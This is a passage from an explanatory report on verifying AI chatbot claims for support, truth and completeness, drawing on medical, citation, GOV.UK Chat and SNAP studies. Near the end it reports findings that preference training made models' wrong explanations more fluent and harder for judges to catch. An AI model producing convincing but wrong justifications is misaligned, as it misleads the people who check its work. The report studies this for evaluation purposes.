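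Errors about the law are harder to undo than errors about a company's own policy. If an airline's assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline, the airline can choose to honour it, and a court may order it to. New York could not make an illegal lockout legal to match its chatbot's wrong answer.

### Advice to act: scoring medical replies by risk

Advice is the kind of claim that users are most likely to act on, since it tells them what to do. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores medical replies by the harm they could do if a patient followed them, and deliberately doesn't judge whether they are correct. The method looks for phrases in six categories:

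- treatment directives, such as "start", "stop" or "increase"
- contraindications, which rule out a drug or an action
- doses
- urgency cues, including both "go to the emergency room" and advice to stay away from doctors
- high-alert medications such as insulin
- overconfident assertions

Each phrase has a weight, which Doshi set by hand. Advice against seeking care weighs more than an ordinary urgency cue, for example. The score of a reply x adds up the weights of the phrases it contains and adjusts for length:

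RSHS(x) = Σ w(p) · n(p, x) / (1 + log(1 + |x|))

w(p) is the weight of phrase p, n(p, x) indicates whether the phrase appears in the reply, and |x| is the number of tokens. Suppose "stop taking" has a weight of 3 and "go to the emergency room" a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, a 20-token reply that contains both phrases scores 4 / 4.04, or about 0.99. In a 200-token reply, they score 4 / 6.30, or about 0.63. Adjusting for length makes some sense when comparing models that differ in wordiness, but "stop taking your insulin" is no safer in a long reply than in a short one.

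Doshi ran 200 made-up patient questions through three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small, older models. These are the shares of replies that contained each of the three most common kinds of phrase:

| | FLAN-T5-small | FLAN-T5-base | FLAN-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment directives | 13.5% | 2.5% | 31.0% |
| Contraindications | 27.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Urgency cues | 0.5% | 2.0% | 33.5% |

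None of the three models gave a dose. Questions that invited treatment advice raised the scores considerably. A fourth model, Phi-3-mini, averaged 0.36, and a tenth of its replies scored about 0.98 or higher. Doshi also measured how relevant each reply was to its question. A few replies combined risky language with low relevance, and these seem the most worrying.

A weakness of the score is that good advice can raise it, as "Go to the emergency room" does when a patient with chest tightness and shortness of breath asks about waiting it out at home. The largest model's many urgency cues may therefore reflect better answers. Doshi says the score signals risk, doesn't detect errors, and is meant for evaluation only. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about current assistants. The categories are more useful than the results, because a builder can use them as a list of phrases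 to check.

A reply that gives no advice scores zero, yet it can be the most dangerous reply. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent models and four medical search tools on their cases. Following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions and wrong advice separately and finds the same imbalance. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong advice. Some of the gap in Wu and colleagues' results comes from strict grading, since their automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the reply only implied it. Even so, a builder who scores only the claims in a reply will overlook a large part of medical risk.

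### Where sorting by type fails

These four kinds are a reasonable first sort, but some claims do much more harm than their type suggests.

A background fact can affect a user's decision even if it contains no number or instruction. The MyCity chatbot said that no New York regulation requires businesses to accept cash, and a restaurant owner who believed it might stop taking cash. A traveller who asks how long a layover to book may miss the flight if the reply mentions in passing, and wrongly, that both terminals are in the same building. A builder can test for this by asking whether the user would act differently if the claim were reversed. The traveller would book the same layover regardless of how many aircraft are in the airline's fleet.

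Advice can also be true in general and wrong for the person who receives it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of each reply twice, first using only the recent conversation and then also using a profile of the user built from their earlier conversations.

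Without the user's profile, sorting conversations by type worked fairly well. Between 33% and 48% of conversations about symptoms and conditions were high-risk, against 8% to 12% of those about general health information. With the profile, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points overall, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for that user. Fitness advice went from one of the safest types to one of the riskiest. Heavy lifting is fine for most people, but it can injure someone who has just had surgery, and checking the advice against a medical reference would confirm that it is sound in general without revealing the risk to that person.

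The exact percentages should be read with some caution because no clinician rated these replies and one bad message was enough to make a whole conversation high-risk. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that raters don't become more pessimistic simply because they read about a user's problems. In their experiment with invented users who asked about health and money, the profiles left the ratings for low-vulnerability users about the same or slightly better. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same replies fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. The problem may extend to other subjects, since *HelpBench* (2026) finds potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten replies about privacy, safety and security, often because the model didn't account for the user's context.

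Waiting for users to mention what matters doesn't solve this. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts people said they would mention or those professionals thought most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. A product that gives personal advice therefore has to ask the user for relevant facts or check the information it already has.

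Finally, a trivial claim can reach millions of people. ChatGPT has over 700 million weekly users, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. If one in a thousand of them read the same wrong closing time for a post office chain and wasted ten minutes, they would lose about 13 years between them. The estimate H only adds up losses, so it can't be used to decide whether that is worse than one injured patient, which is a moral question. But a claim that is the same for everyone needs only one check, unlike a ticket price that must be looked up for each passenger, so it is worth checking even when each reader has little to lose.

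### The airline's five claims

The bereaved passenger's reply contains one background fact and at least one claim of each of the four kinds:

| Claim | Kind | What happens if it is wrong | Could the passenger notice? | Who receives it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many airlines offer bereavement fares | Background fact | Usually nothing | Yes, with a quick search | Most people who ask | Low |
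| Your ticket cost $840 | Number | The passenger expects the wrong refund, and the airline can correct it | Yes, from the receipt | One passenger | Low to moderate |
| Within 90 days of travel | Policy statement with a number | The passenger files late and loses the discount, unless the airline makes an exception | No | Everyone who asks | High |
| If the deceased was a close relative | Eligibility rule | The passenger buys a ticket without qualifying, or gives up a valid claim | No | Everyone who asks | High |
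| Book now and send the form later | Advice to act | The passenger pays at once and may lose the discount | Only after paying | Everyone who asks | High |

A model without the booking record is more likely to get the price wrong than any other claim, but a wrong price ranks fourth for harm. The price may still be worth checking, because a single lookup shows whether it is right.

These ratings assume an average passenger. If the passenger has mentioned that the deceased was an uncle, "close relative" becomes the most important phrase in the reply, because the rest of the reply depends on whether the airline counts uncles. If the passenger can only afford the trip at the reduced fare, following the advice to "book now" could cost them money they need for rent, and a refund two months later would not fully make up for that.

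## What evidence has to show: support, truth and completeness

Suppose the airline checks the claim "You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days of travel", and its software finds a page on the airline's site with the same deadline. The claim then has support, meaning it follows from the source given for it. It may still be false, because the page could be out of date. Even if it is true, the reply may be incomplete, meaning it leaves out something that would change the passenger's decision.

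Each of these standards can fail while the other two hold:

| What the airline finds | Supported | True | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited page is last year's fare table. The deadline was 90 days then and is 30 now. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The deadline is 90 days, but the cited page is about baggage. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The deadline is 90 days and the cited page is current, but passengers must request the fare before they fly, and the reply omits this. | Yes | Yes | No |

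A reply can also be only supported, only true or only complete. If last year's fare table had no rule about requesting the fare first, a reply taken from it would be supported but neither true nor complete. A lucky guess of 90 days would be true, but it would have no source and would leave out the request rule. A reply that mentioned every condition that matters but made up all the details would be complete but neither supported nor true.

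An authoritative source is the record or text that settles a claim. The booking record settles the ticket price, and the tariff in force today settles the deadline. Showing that such a source supports a claim comes close to showing that the claim is true. Completeness has to be checked across the whole reply, because a checker that takes one claim at a time will miss the omission if the reply leaves out the tariff's request rule.

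### Testing support by entailment

Software usually tests support by checking whether the source entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. "Passengers may apply up to 90 days after their outbound flight" entails "passengers may apply a month after their outbound flight". It doesn't entail "you can claim within 90 days of travel", because a passenger could reasonably count the 90 days from the flight home.

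To run the test, the software splits the reply into claims and collects the pages that each claim cites. It then gives a checker one claim at a time with its pages, and the checker returns a verdict, often with a confidence score. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran a test of this kind on Google's AI Overviews. Their checker was HallOumi, an open-source model trained to compare statements with documents. Each statement got one of four verdicts:

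- supported, if a cited page backs it
- unsupported, if the checker could read every cited page and none backs it
- indeterminate, if no readable page backs it but at least one cited page was unavailable
- uncited, if Google attached no source

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

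The checker also makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 supported, while HallOumi classified 54 as supported. The two disagreed on 19 statements, 16 of which the people judged supported and HallOumi flagged as unsupported. HallOumi therefore wrongly flagged 16 of the 67 supported statements (24%) and caught 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (91%).

These error rates make it possible to correct HallOumi's overall result. If q is the share of statements that the checker passes, s the share of supported statements that it passes, and w the share of unsupported statements that it wrongly passes, then:

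true share supported = (q − w) / (s − w)

HallOumi passed 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. In a hand-checked sample of 100 statements, it passed 51 of the 67 that were supported (s = 51/67) and 3 of the 33 that were not (w = 3/33). Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements were supported, which matches the published figure. The range is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the sample is small. Builders who use such a checker should test it the same way on their own product's replies, because withholding everything HallOumi flagged would also remove about a quarter of the supported statements.

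### How often citations support the sentences they follow

*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, defines two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible accurate citations that the answer includes. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The answer could have included ten accurate citations, so its thoroughness is 4/10. For most products, accuracy matters more, because a link to a page that doesn't contain the deadline makes a guess look like a checked fact, while a passenger loses little if a second supporting page goes uncited.

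Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with physician-written criteria for each answer. The overviews contained 24,060 statements. Just over half of the statements had citations that HallOumi could score. The 56.7% above is the estimated share of those statements that were supported. Another 20.8% of all the statements were factual claims with no citation.

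Other researchers found much better support on easier questions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported. The questions in that study were non-medical and much simpler, according to Agnoli and colleagues, and the checker was a general language model instead of a specialised one. Support in the health answers also declined somewhat as questions became more complex. No single figure describes all AI citations, so a builder can't assume that a published one applies to their product.

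The health study is more useful for comparing the three standards, because it measured all of them on the same answers:

| Standard | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Cited statements that a cited page backs, after correction | 56.7% |
| Truth | Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% |
| Truth | Overviews that made a specific inaccurate or harmful claim physicians had warned against | 22.2% |
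| Completeness | Completeness points earned on the physicians' criteria | 21.6% |

The two truth results differ because the grader, a language model (GPT-4.1), was asked to check different things. It usually found no errors when asked whether an overview contained any factual error, but it found many more when asked about a particular one, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews that had passed the general check and had a specific error to test for, 28% contained one. The two checks apply to different sets of questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a checker does better when told what mistake to look for.

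Support had almost no correlation (0.01) with the combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that Google's model may write an answer from its training and look for matching sources afterwards. Their data can't show whether it does. A simpler reason to expect a weak relationship is that 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, and a support check covers only the claims an answer contains.

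The 21.6% for completeness probably overstates the harm. Physicians listed a median of 12 criteria per question, overviews average 283 words, and many of the missing points would not have changed what the reader did.

Counting citations does not replace checking them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its replies and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. The comparison covers too few models (six) to rule out a moderate relationship between citation rate and accuracy, but it gives no reason to treat a reply with more links as better checked.

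### How GOV.UK Chat restricts its sources

GOV.UK Chat is a good test of whether a chatbot limited to official sources does better than AI Overviews, which draw on the open web. The British government launched it in its mobile app in May 2026 to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. Many of these questions are about eligibility rules, where omitting one condition can reverse the answer.

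Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record, describe how a question becomes an answer:

1. A pattern-matching program rejects questions that contain phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. A model also checks for attempts to trick the chatbot into misbehaving.
2. A language model routes the question. It distinguishes greetings, requests for advice and real questions about guidance, and picks a response strategy for each. Someone who asks for personal advice gets a pointer to guidance instead.
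3. A search program finds relevant passages. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, of which about 100,000 remain after filters remove personal data and unsuitable material. The search favours current pages and authoritative types of document.
4. Anthropic's Claude model writes an answer, under instructions to use only those passages, and links to the pages. If GOV.UK doesn't contain a full answer, the chatbot gives a partial one.
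5. Another model call, the output guardrail, examines the answer before the user sees it.

The team judged each new version on six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. Groundedness measures support, since it requires answers to follow strictly from the retrieved passages. The team defines factual accuracy as verifying all facts against GOV.UK, so it also measures support rather than truth, but with the whole site as the source. An answer could pass both tests and still be false if a guidance page oversimplified the law. For most questions this is a sensible compromise, because a government department is about as close to an authoritative source as a chatbot can get without consulting statutes.

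Unlike many builders, the team has a separate criterion for completeness. To measure it, the team wrote ideal answers to sample questions and calculated factual recall, which normally means the share of facts in the ideal answer that also appear in the chatbot's. This only works in testing, because when a member of the public asks a new question, there is no ideal answer to compare with the reply.

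### The output guardrail

The team added the output guardrail in 2024, after testers trying to provoke bad answers found problems that better instructions to the model wouldn't fix. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), an internal decision record, compares three designs. The first makes a separate model call for each rule, which is flexible and shows clearly which rule an answer breaks. The second puts all the rules into a single call. The third trains a specialised model, which needs a large set of examples and retraining.

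The team chose the single call because it had done well in tests, and it is faster, costs less and uses less of the provider's rate limit. The drawbacks were less transparency and the risk that a long, complicated prompt would fail. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, shows that the checker now returns the numbers of the rules an answer broke, such as "3, 4", which recovers some of the transparency without the extra calls.

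The team worried most about false alarms, because blocking good answers would make the chatbot less useful. It was willing to miss some bad answers because the first users were in a closed pilot. That reasoning became weaker once the chatbot opened to the public.

The guardrail is also a different kind of check from the entailment test. Its listed targets include personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, and the transparency record adds tone, quality and advice in general. None of these documents describes a step that compares each claim in a live answer with the retrieved passages. Whether the passages support the claims depends mostly on the instructions to the model and on testing before release.

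### Results of the pilots

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope and took an average of 10.7 seconds per answer.

If the 90% applies to the answered questions, then out of every 100 questions within scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer. The assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, and many of the 10% they marked inaccurate were incomplete, dealing with one part of a question and missing another.

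Users wanted faster answers. The team is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest, but they would need to redesign some guardrails because a checker can't examine text the model hasn't written yet.

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March, and that performance stayed at the pilot level. At the pilot rates, up to 1,300 of the answers would have been inaccurate. An average over all topics can't show whether the errors were about driving lessons or tax bills.

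### Failures after the launch

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, reports tests of the chatbot on common tax questions in May. Some answers were good, including one that meets all three standards of support, truth and completeness. When the testers asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant they had to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the £10,000 threshold, explained that £5,000 was below it, and mentioned that other circumstances could still require a return.

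Other answers did not. The childcare answer below comes from The Times, as described in Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026). The rental answer comes from Which?, the consumer organisation.

| Question | The chatbot's answer | Main fault | Would a support check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is capital gains tax due if I give my sister a house? | No | False as a general rule | Probably, if it has the right page |
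| My pension is £33,000. Do I have to repay my winter fuel payment? | No | True only if the person has little other income | Perhaps not |
| Do I keep Tax-Free Childcare if my income rises by £1,000 from £99,000? | Yes, no upper limit affects you at that level | Omits the £100,000 threshold | Probably not |
| How do I pay tax on rent? | Gives the tax-free amount, reporting limits and a deadline | Omits rules on expenses and new reporting duties | No |

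**The gifted house.** The tax authority, HMRC, generally treats a gift as if the owner had sold it at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the gain. Some givers will owe nothing, but a page that explains this rule would not support a flat "no". A support check would probably flag the answer if the search had found such a page. If the search had found only an unrelated page, the checker should still report that the claim lacked support. Of the four answers, this is the only one for which checking support would probably have been enough.

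Pensioners with taxable income above £35,000 have to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy. A checker that treats the £33,000 pension as the person's whole income would find that the rule supports "no". But the person might also have income from rent or savings, and another £2,001 of taxable income would reverse the answer. Further down, the chatbot suggested that the user check their total income, so a completeness test of the whole reply might pass it as well. LITRG worried that people would read only the first line. A better first line would be "No, unless your total taxable income is over £35,000", which is hardly longer and is correct for everyone.

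A parent loses Tax-Free Childcare if their expected adjusted net income, which is taxable income after certain deductions, goes over £100,000. A Treasury minister confirmed the threshold in Parliament and explained that it applies to each individual, not the household (Murray (2025), in *Childcare*). A £1,000 rise from £99,000 brings a parent to exactly £100,000. If these figures are adjusted net income, the parent is still eligible and the chatbot's conclusion was right, but one more pound would have made it wrong. An entailment test could pass the conclusion because £100,000 is not over the limit, but a parent deciding whether to accept a slightly larger raise, or a bonus later in the year, needed to know about the threshold.

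The consumer group Which? found the same pattern in an answer about income tax. When asked whether tax starts at earnings of £12,570, the chatbot said it doesn't, which is correct only because tax starts one penny above that amount.

In its first answer about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the October deadline for new landlords to register. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, and that those earning over £50,000 have new digital reporting duties. When the tester asked directly about the reporting duties, the chatbot explained them in detail. The guidance was already available, so adding more official documents would not have fixed the first answer.

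The guardrail didn't stop any of these answers, but it did stop another. Which? asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax, and on the third attempt received a message that the answer hadn't met the content guidelines because it might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice. The block fitted the chatbot's design, which rules out personal advice. But it shows that a guardrail that checks the form of an answer can withhold a reply about a published subject while letting a misleading one through.

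The published failures don't give an error rate. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was lower than 90%, but it tested few questions, and testers look for weak points. The similarity between the winter fuel and childcare answers is more informative: both depend on a fact about the user that the chatbot didn't have. The team had built the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but these questions look clear to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

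The user bears most of the loss. Which? explains that people still owe any tax due and may face a penalty. HMRC's own wrong advice can bind it if the taxpayer reasonably relied on that advice and enforcing the law would be grossly unfair. Because the app keeps telling people to check the guidance, a taxpayer would probably struggle to meet that test.

### Public Benefits Bench

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests completeness on eligibility rules more systematically. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published it in June with support from the Center for Civic Futures. It covers SNAP, the largest food assistance program in the United States, whose rules differ between states and sometimes between counties. (A separate set of SNAP questions, from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, in *SNAP scenarios*, serves to study how chatbots affect caseworkers' accuracy.)

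The benchmark has 459 questions from all 50 states and two territories, and published scores use a random 230 of them. SNAP policy experts approved a list of criteria for each question. One model answers, a second plays the client and supplies personal details when asked, and a third judges the conversation against the criteria. The score is the share of criteria that a model meets, although the benchmark's summary of its first version describes it as the share of answers that were correct. An answer could meet six of seven criteria and miss the one that decides whether a family qualifies.

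The judge is somewhat harsh. It marked 15 criteria as failed that human experts had passed, and 7 as passed that the experts had failed, so the scores are probably a few points too low.

Vals AI ran each model with and without web search, and with either a single reply or a full conversation. The archived first version of the benchmark has the same four conditions, and the average scores differ a great deal:

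| Condition | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one reply | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Web search, one reply | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation and web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Both tools help in both versions, but conversation adds 7 points in the first version and 24.5 in version 1.1, so it is hard to say how much it helps. The first version's averages include one extra model, Claude Fable 5, but removing it would lower the 42.9% average only to about 41%.

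Vals AI compares the benefit of conversation to a caseworker's interview, in which better questions lead to better answers. That probably explains part of the gain. But in the published sample conversation, the simulated client asks the follow-up questions and the model answers them at length. Some of the gain may come from clients asking about whatever the first reply left out, and real clients often don't know what is missing.

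The benchmark doesn't show how models perform when given official documents. Vals AI recommends that states build chatbots on their internal manuals and policy notices, but leaves testing this to future research. The argument for such chatbots is that models' mistakes are often about local office procedures that no public website describes.

In the sample conversation, for example, a client in Missouri asks how long unspent benefits stay on their card after they stop qualifying. Federal rules let a state remove benefits either after 274 days without account activity or 274 days after each deposit. The model explains both options with sources, says it can't find out which one Missouri uses because the state's policy memos are behind a password, and advises spending each deposit within nine months. The judge passed it on only three of five criteria. According to the benchmark's notes, Missouri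 counts from the deposit, which the model never confirmed. But its advice is safe under either rule, so the missing fact would probably not have changed what the client did. By the definition of completeness used here, the answer is better than its score suggests.

On 12 October 2026, the leaders were Claude Opus 5 with 76.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9% and a model called Wonder Full with 73.8%. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* still showed a top score of 77% in late November. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%. Claude Opus 5 also needed about 30 minutes per question, which is too slow for a chatbot like GOV.UK Chat.

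### Why the first version is called saturated

According to a notice on the archived page, Vals AI no longer runs the first version on new models because performance has "saturated". The results on the same page don't fit the usual meaning of that word. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI testing, defines saturation as the point where the best models score near the ceiling and too close together to tell apart. In the first version, the top model scored 71.7%, almost 10 points ahead of the next, and the page's conclusion is that every model falls short.

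Vals AI gives no other explanation on either version's page. Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) records that when one of its earlier legal benchmarks was close to saturation, the company wrote harder and more current questions. Here it kept the same number of questions and criteria and the same judge, but scores still changed. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 53.1% to 36.6%. Vals AI most likely changed how it runs or grades the test, replaced the old version and put its standard archive notice on the page, though this is a guess. Nothing in the scores suggests that models have mastered SNAP rules.

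### Writing down what a complete answer contains

Physicians' criteria, the GOV.UK team's ideal answers and the SNAP experts' lists all set out in advance what people who know the subject think a complete answer must include. A live product can use such lists too, for the few rules that many users ask about. The checker then tests whether the reply entails each condition on the list, whereas the test for support is whether the source entails each claim in the reply.

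For the airline, a list for the bereavement fare might take an employee an afternoon. The employee would start from the tariff and ask of each condition whether a passenger who didn't know it might make a different choice. Applied to the five claims in the reply, the exercise looks like this:

| Claim | What settles it | What the reply may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Many airlines offer bereavement fares | Several airlines' current fare pages | Whether this airline is one of them |
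| Your ticket cost $840 | The booking record | Whether the discount applies to taxes and fees |
| Within 90 days of travel | The tariff in force | Which flight the 90 days run from |
| If the deceased was a close relative | The tariff's definition | Whether an uncle counts |
| Book now and send the form later | The tariff's rule on claims after booking | Whether every type of ticket qualifies |

Leaving out a condition could do the most damage. Suppose an airline accepts late forms except for its cheapest tickets. "Book now and send the form later" would pass a support check against the rule on late forms, and a passenger short of money would reasonably book the cheapest ticket. The exception has to appear in the same sentence as the advice, because a passenger who has already paid can't use it.

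## Whether the check can be left to the user

Each rule takes an afternoon of work, and an airline may have hundreds of them. It would take less work to show every answer with links to its sources and a warning that the answer may be wrong, and let passengers verify whatever matters to them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the check to the user. Passengers know things the airline doesn't, such as whether the deceased was an uncle and how much losing the discount would hurt them financially. If users do the checking, someone who only wants to know whether bereavement fares exist doesn't have to wait while software checks a refund deadline. Users can also catch errors that the builder's checker missed. GOV.UK Chat already relies on users to some extent when it reminds them to double-check its answers.

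The proposal makes four assumptions:

- Users can tell which claims matter and which might be wrong.
- They open the links.
- They can judge from the source or the explanation whether the claim is right.
- The warning moves responsibility for an error from the company to the user.

### Whether users notice wrong answers

Caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits should be good at spotting a wrong answer about eligibility. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 of them, who worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and had four years of experience on average.

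The researchers wrote a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the food assistance program. They took the topics from errors that auditors often find in real cases, such as unreported income, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. They then collected language models' answers to 89 of the questions. Experts picked the most helpful correct answer to each of these questions and, for 35 of them, the most plausible wrong one.

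Each caseworker answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong out of 45) to 100%.

The control group got 49% right. Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to 76%. Those that were 80% to 93% accurate raised it by 24 points, and even those that were 53% to 73% accurate raised it by 8. On average, showing people unchecked answers from a fairly good chatbot is better than giving them no help.

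The average hides what happened when a suggestion was wrong. These are the shares of correct answers on the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion available:

| | Easy questions | Medium | Hard | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75.0% | 53.9% | 22.4% | 38.0% |
| Correct suggestion | 85.4% | 79.1% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| Wrong suggestion | 29.7% | 22.2% | 13.2% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse overall than random guessing, which would score 20% to 25%. Their scores fell most on easy questions, which most of them could have answered alone. A builder therefore can't assume that users who know the subject will catch an error.

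We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If p is the share of correct suggestions, caseworkers should get 85.4p + 29.7(1 − p) percent of easy questions right. That exceeds the 75% they manage alone only if p is above 81%. On hard questions, the chatbot helps once it is right about 17% of the time. The estimate for easy questions is shaky because there were only four of them. The calculation also assumes that people follow a suggestion equally often whether the chatbot is good or bad, which seems to be what happened.

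Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. The correlation between caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically none. They also didn't slow down to examine the suggestions. The median time per question was 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without.

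Caseworkers also failed to follow correct suggestions. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of hard questions correctly, when they could have scored 100% by agreeing every time. The general warning in the proposal doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, so it may just make people trust every sentence a bit less, including the correct ones. Gosciak and colleagues cite limited evidence that warnings work and caution that warnings could reduce trust in correct suggestions.

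Having the relevant details didn't solve the problem either. Four questions in each test had answers that depended on the client's details, which were displayed above the question. For example, a client over 60 can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability can't. Caseworkers did worse on these questions, with or without a chatbot. Similarly, a passenger may know that the deceased was an uncle but not realise that the fare depends on the relationship.

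The experiment is not a full test of the proposal, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to use outside sources and the suggestions had no links. The results show how well people recognise a wrong answer by reading it, and they might have done better if they could look it up. The questions were also hard by design, and caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. Of the caseworkers, 37% failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers have many demands on their attention. The same is true of other users, such as passengers arranging a funeral.

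### Whether users open the links

Some caseworkers in the same city had access to a chatbot that provided links. Nava, a company that builds software for government services, tested it for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, says the chatbot answered only from Nava-approved sources and linked to them. When a question was out of scope, it was supposed to reply "I don't know the answer" or offer a link.

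About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. At that rate, few people would learn from experience which kinds of answer to distrust. The case study reports prompt counts and satisfaction, but not how often anyone opened a link or caught an error by doing so.

It also reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an estimated 40%. That figure seems to come from the randomised experiment, where accuracy rose by an average of 21 points from a base of 49%, rather than from caseworkers using the chatbot at work. It is therefore not evidence that links helped.

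The evidence on links is thus indirect, but opening them is only part of what has to go right. The share of readers who notice an error through a link is:

d = o · s · r

Here o is the share of users who open the link, s is the share of those who reach a page that shows the claim is wrong, and r is the share of those who then find the passage and apply it correctly. Suppose 20% of passengers open the link, 70% of them reach a page with the right rule, and half of those work out what it means for their ticket. Then 7% notice the error. If every passenger opened the link, only 35% would notice it. These numbers are invented, but 70% is higher than the rate of support that Agnoli and colleagues found for Google's health answers.

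A link can still be worth including, since it adds no work for the reader and helps anyone who is already suspicious. But it can't replace a check on a claim that most readers have no reason to doubt.

### Whether users can judge the source or the explanation

Official sources can be harder to read than the answers that cite them. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot wrote at a late high school level, while the policy manuals it drew on were at college level. The recommended level for the public is eighth grade, or about age 13. A client who can't follow the answer is unlikely to understand the manual.

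Many products explain their answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading judged a model's answers to competition-style maths problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's working. They judged 83.6% correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. The difference, about four judgements out of 152, is too small to show that explanations do harm, but the study found no sign of a benefit.

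The students could mostly check the maths themselves. Readers who can't may gain more from seeing the working. When three language models judged the same answers without reasoning first, seeing the working raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. But a mathematical explanation contains the steps that make the answer true, so a reader can check each one. An airline's assistant can explain the deadline it gives only by stating the policy, and the user can't tell from that statement whether the policy exists.

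Zhu and colleagues also asked whether better models are easier to check. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judge got it right without the explanation. They then measure how often the judge is correct with the explanation in each group, and average the four results:

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

TP counts right answers the judge accepted, and FN counts right answers they rejected. FP counts wrong answers the judge accepted, and TN counts wrong answers they rejected. The equal weights prevent a judge from scoring well without checking the answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time but scores only 0.5 on this measure because they miss every error.

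Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, with most of the difference on wrong answers. Training can also make errors harder to spot. After a stage of training on people's preferences between replies, the small open model Tulu 3.1's score on wrong answers that the judge had at first accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues think this training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

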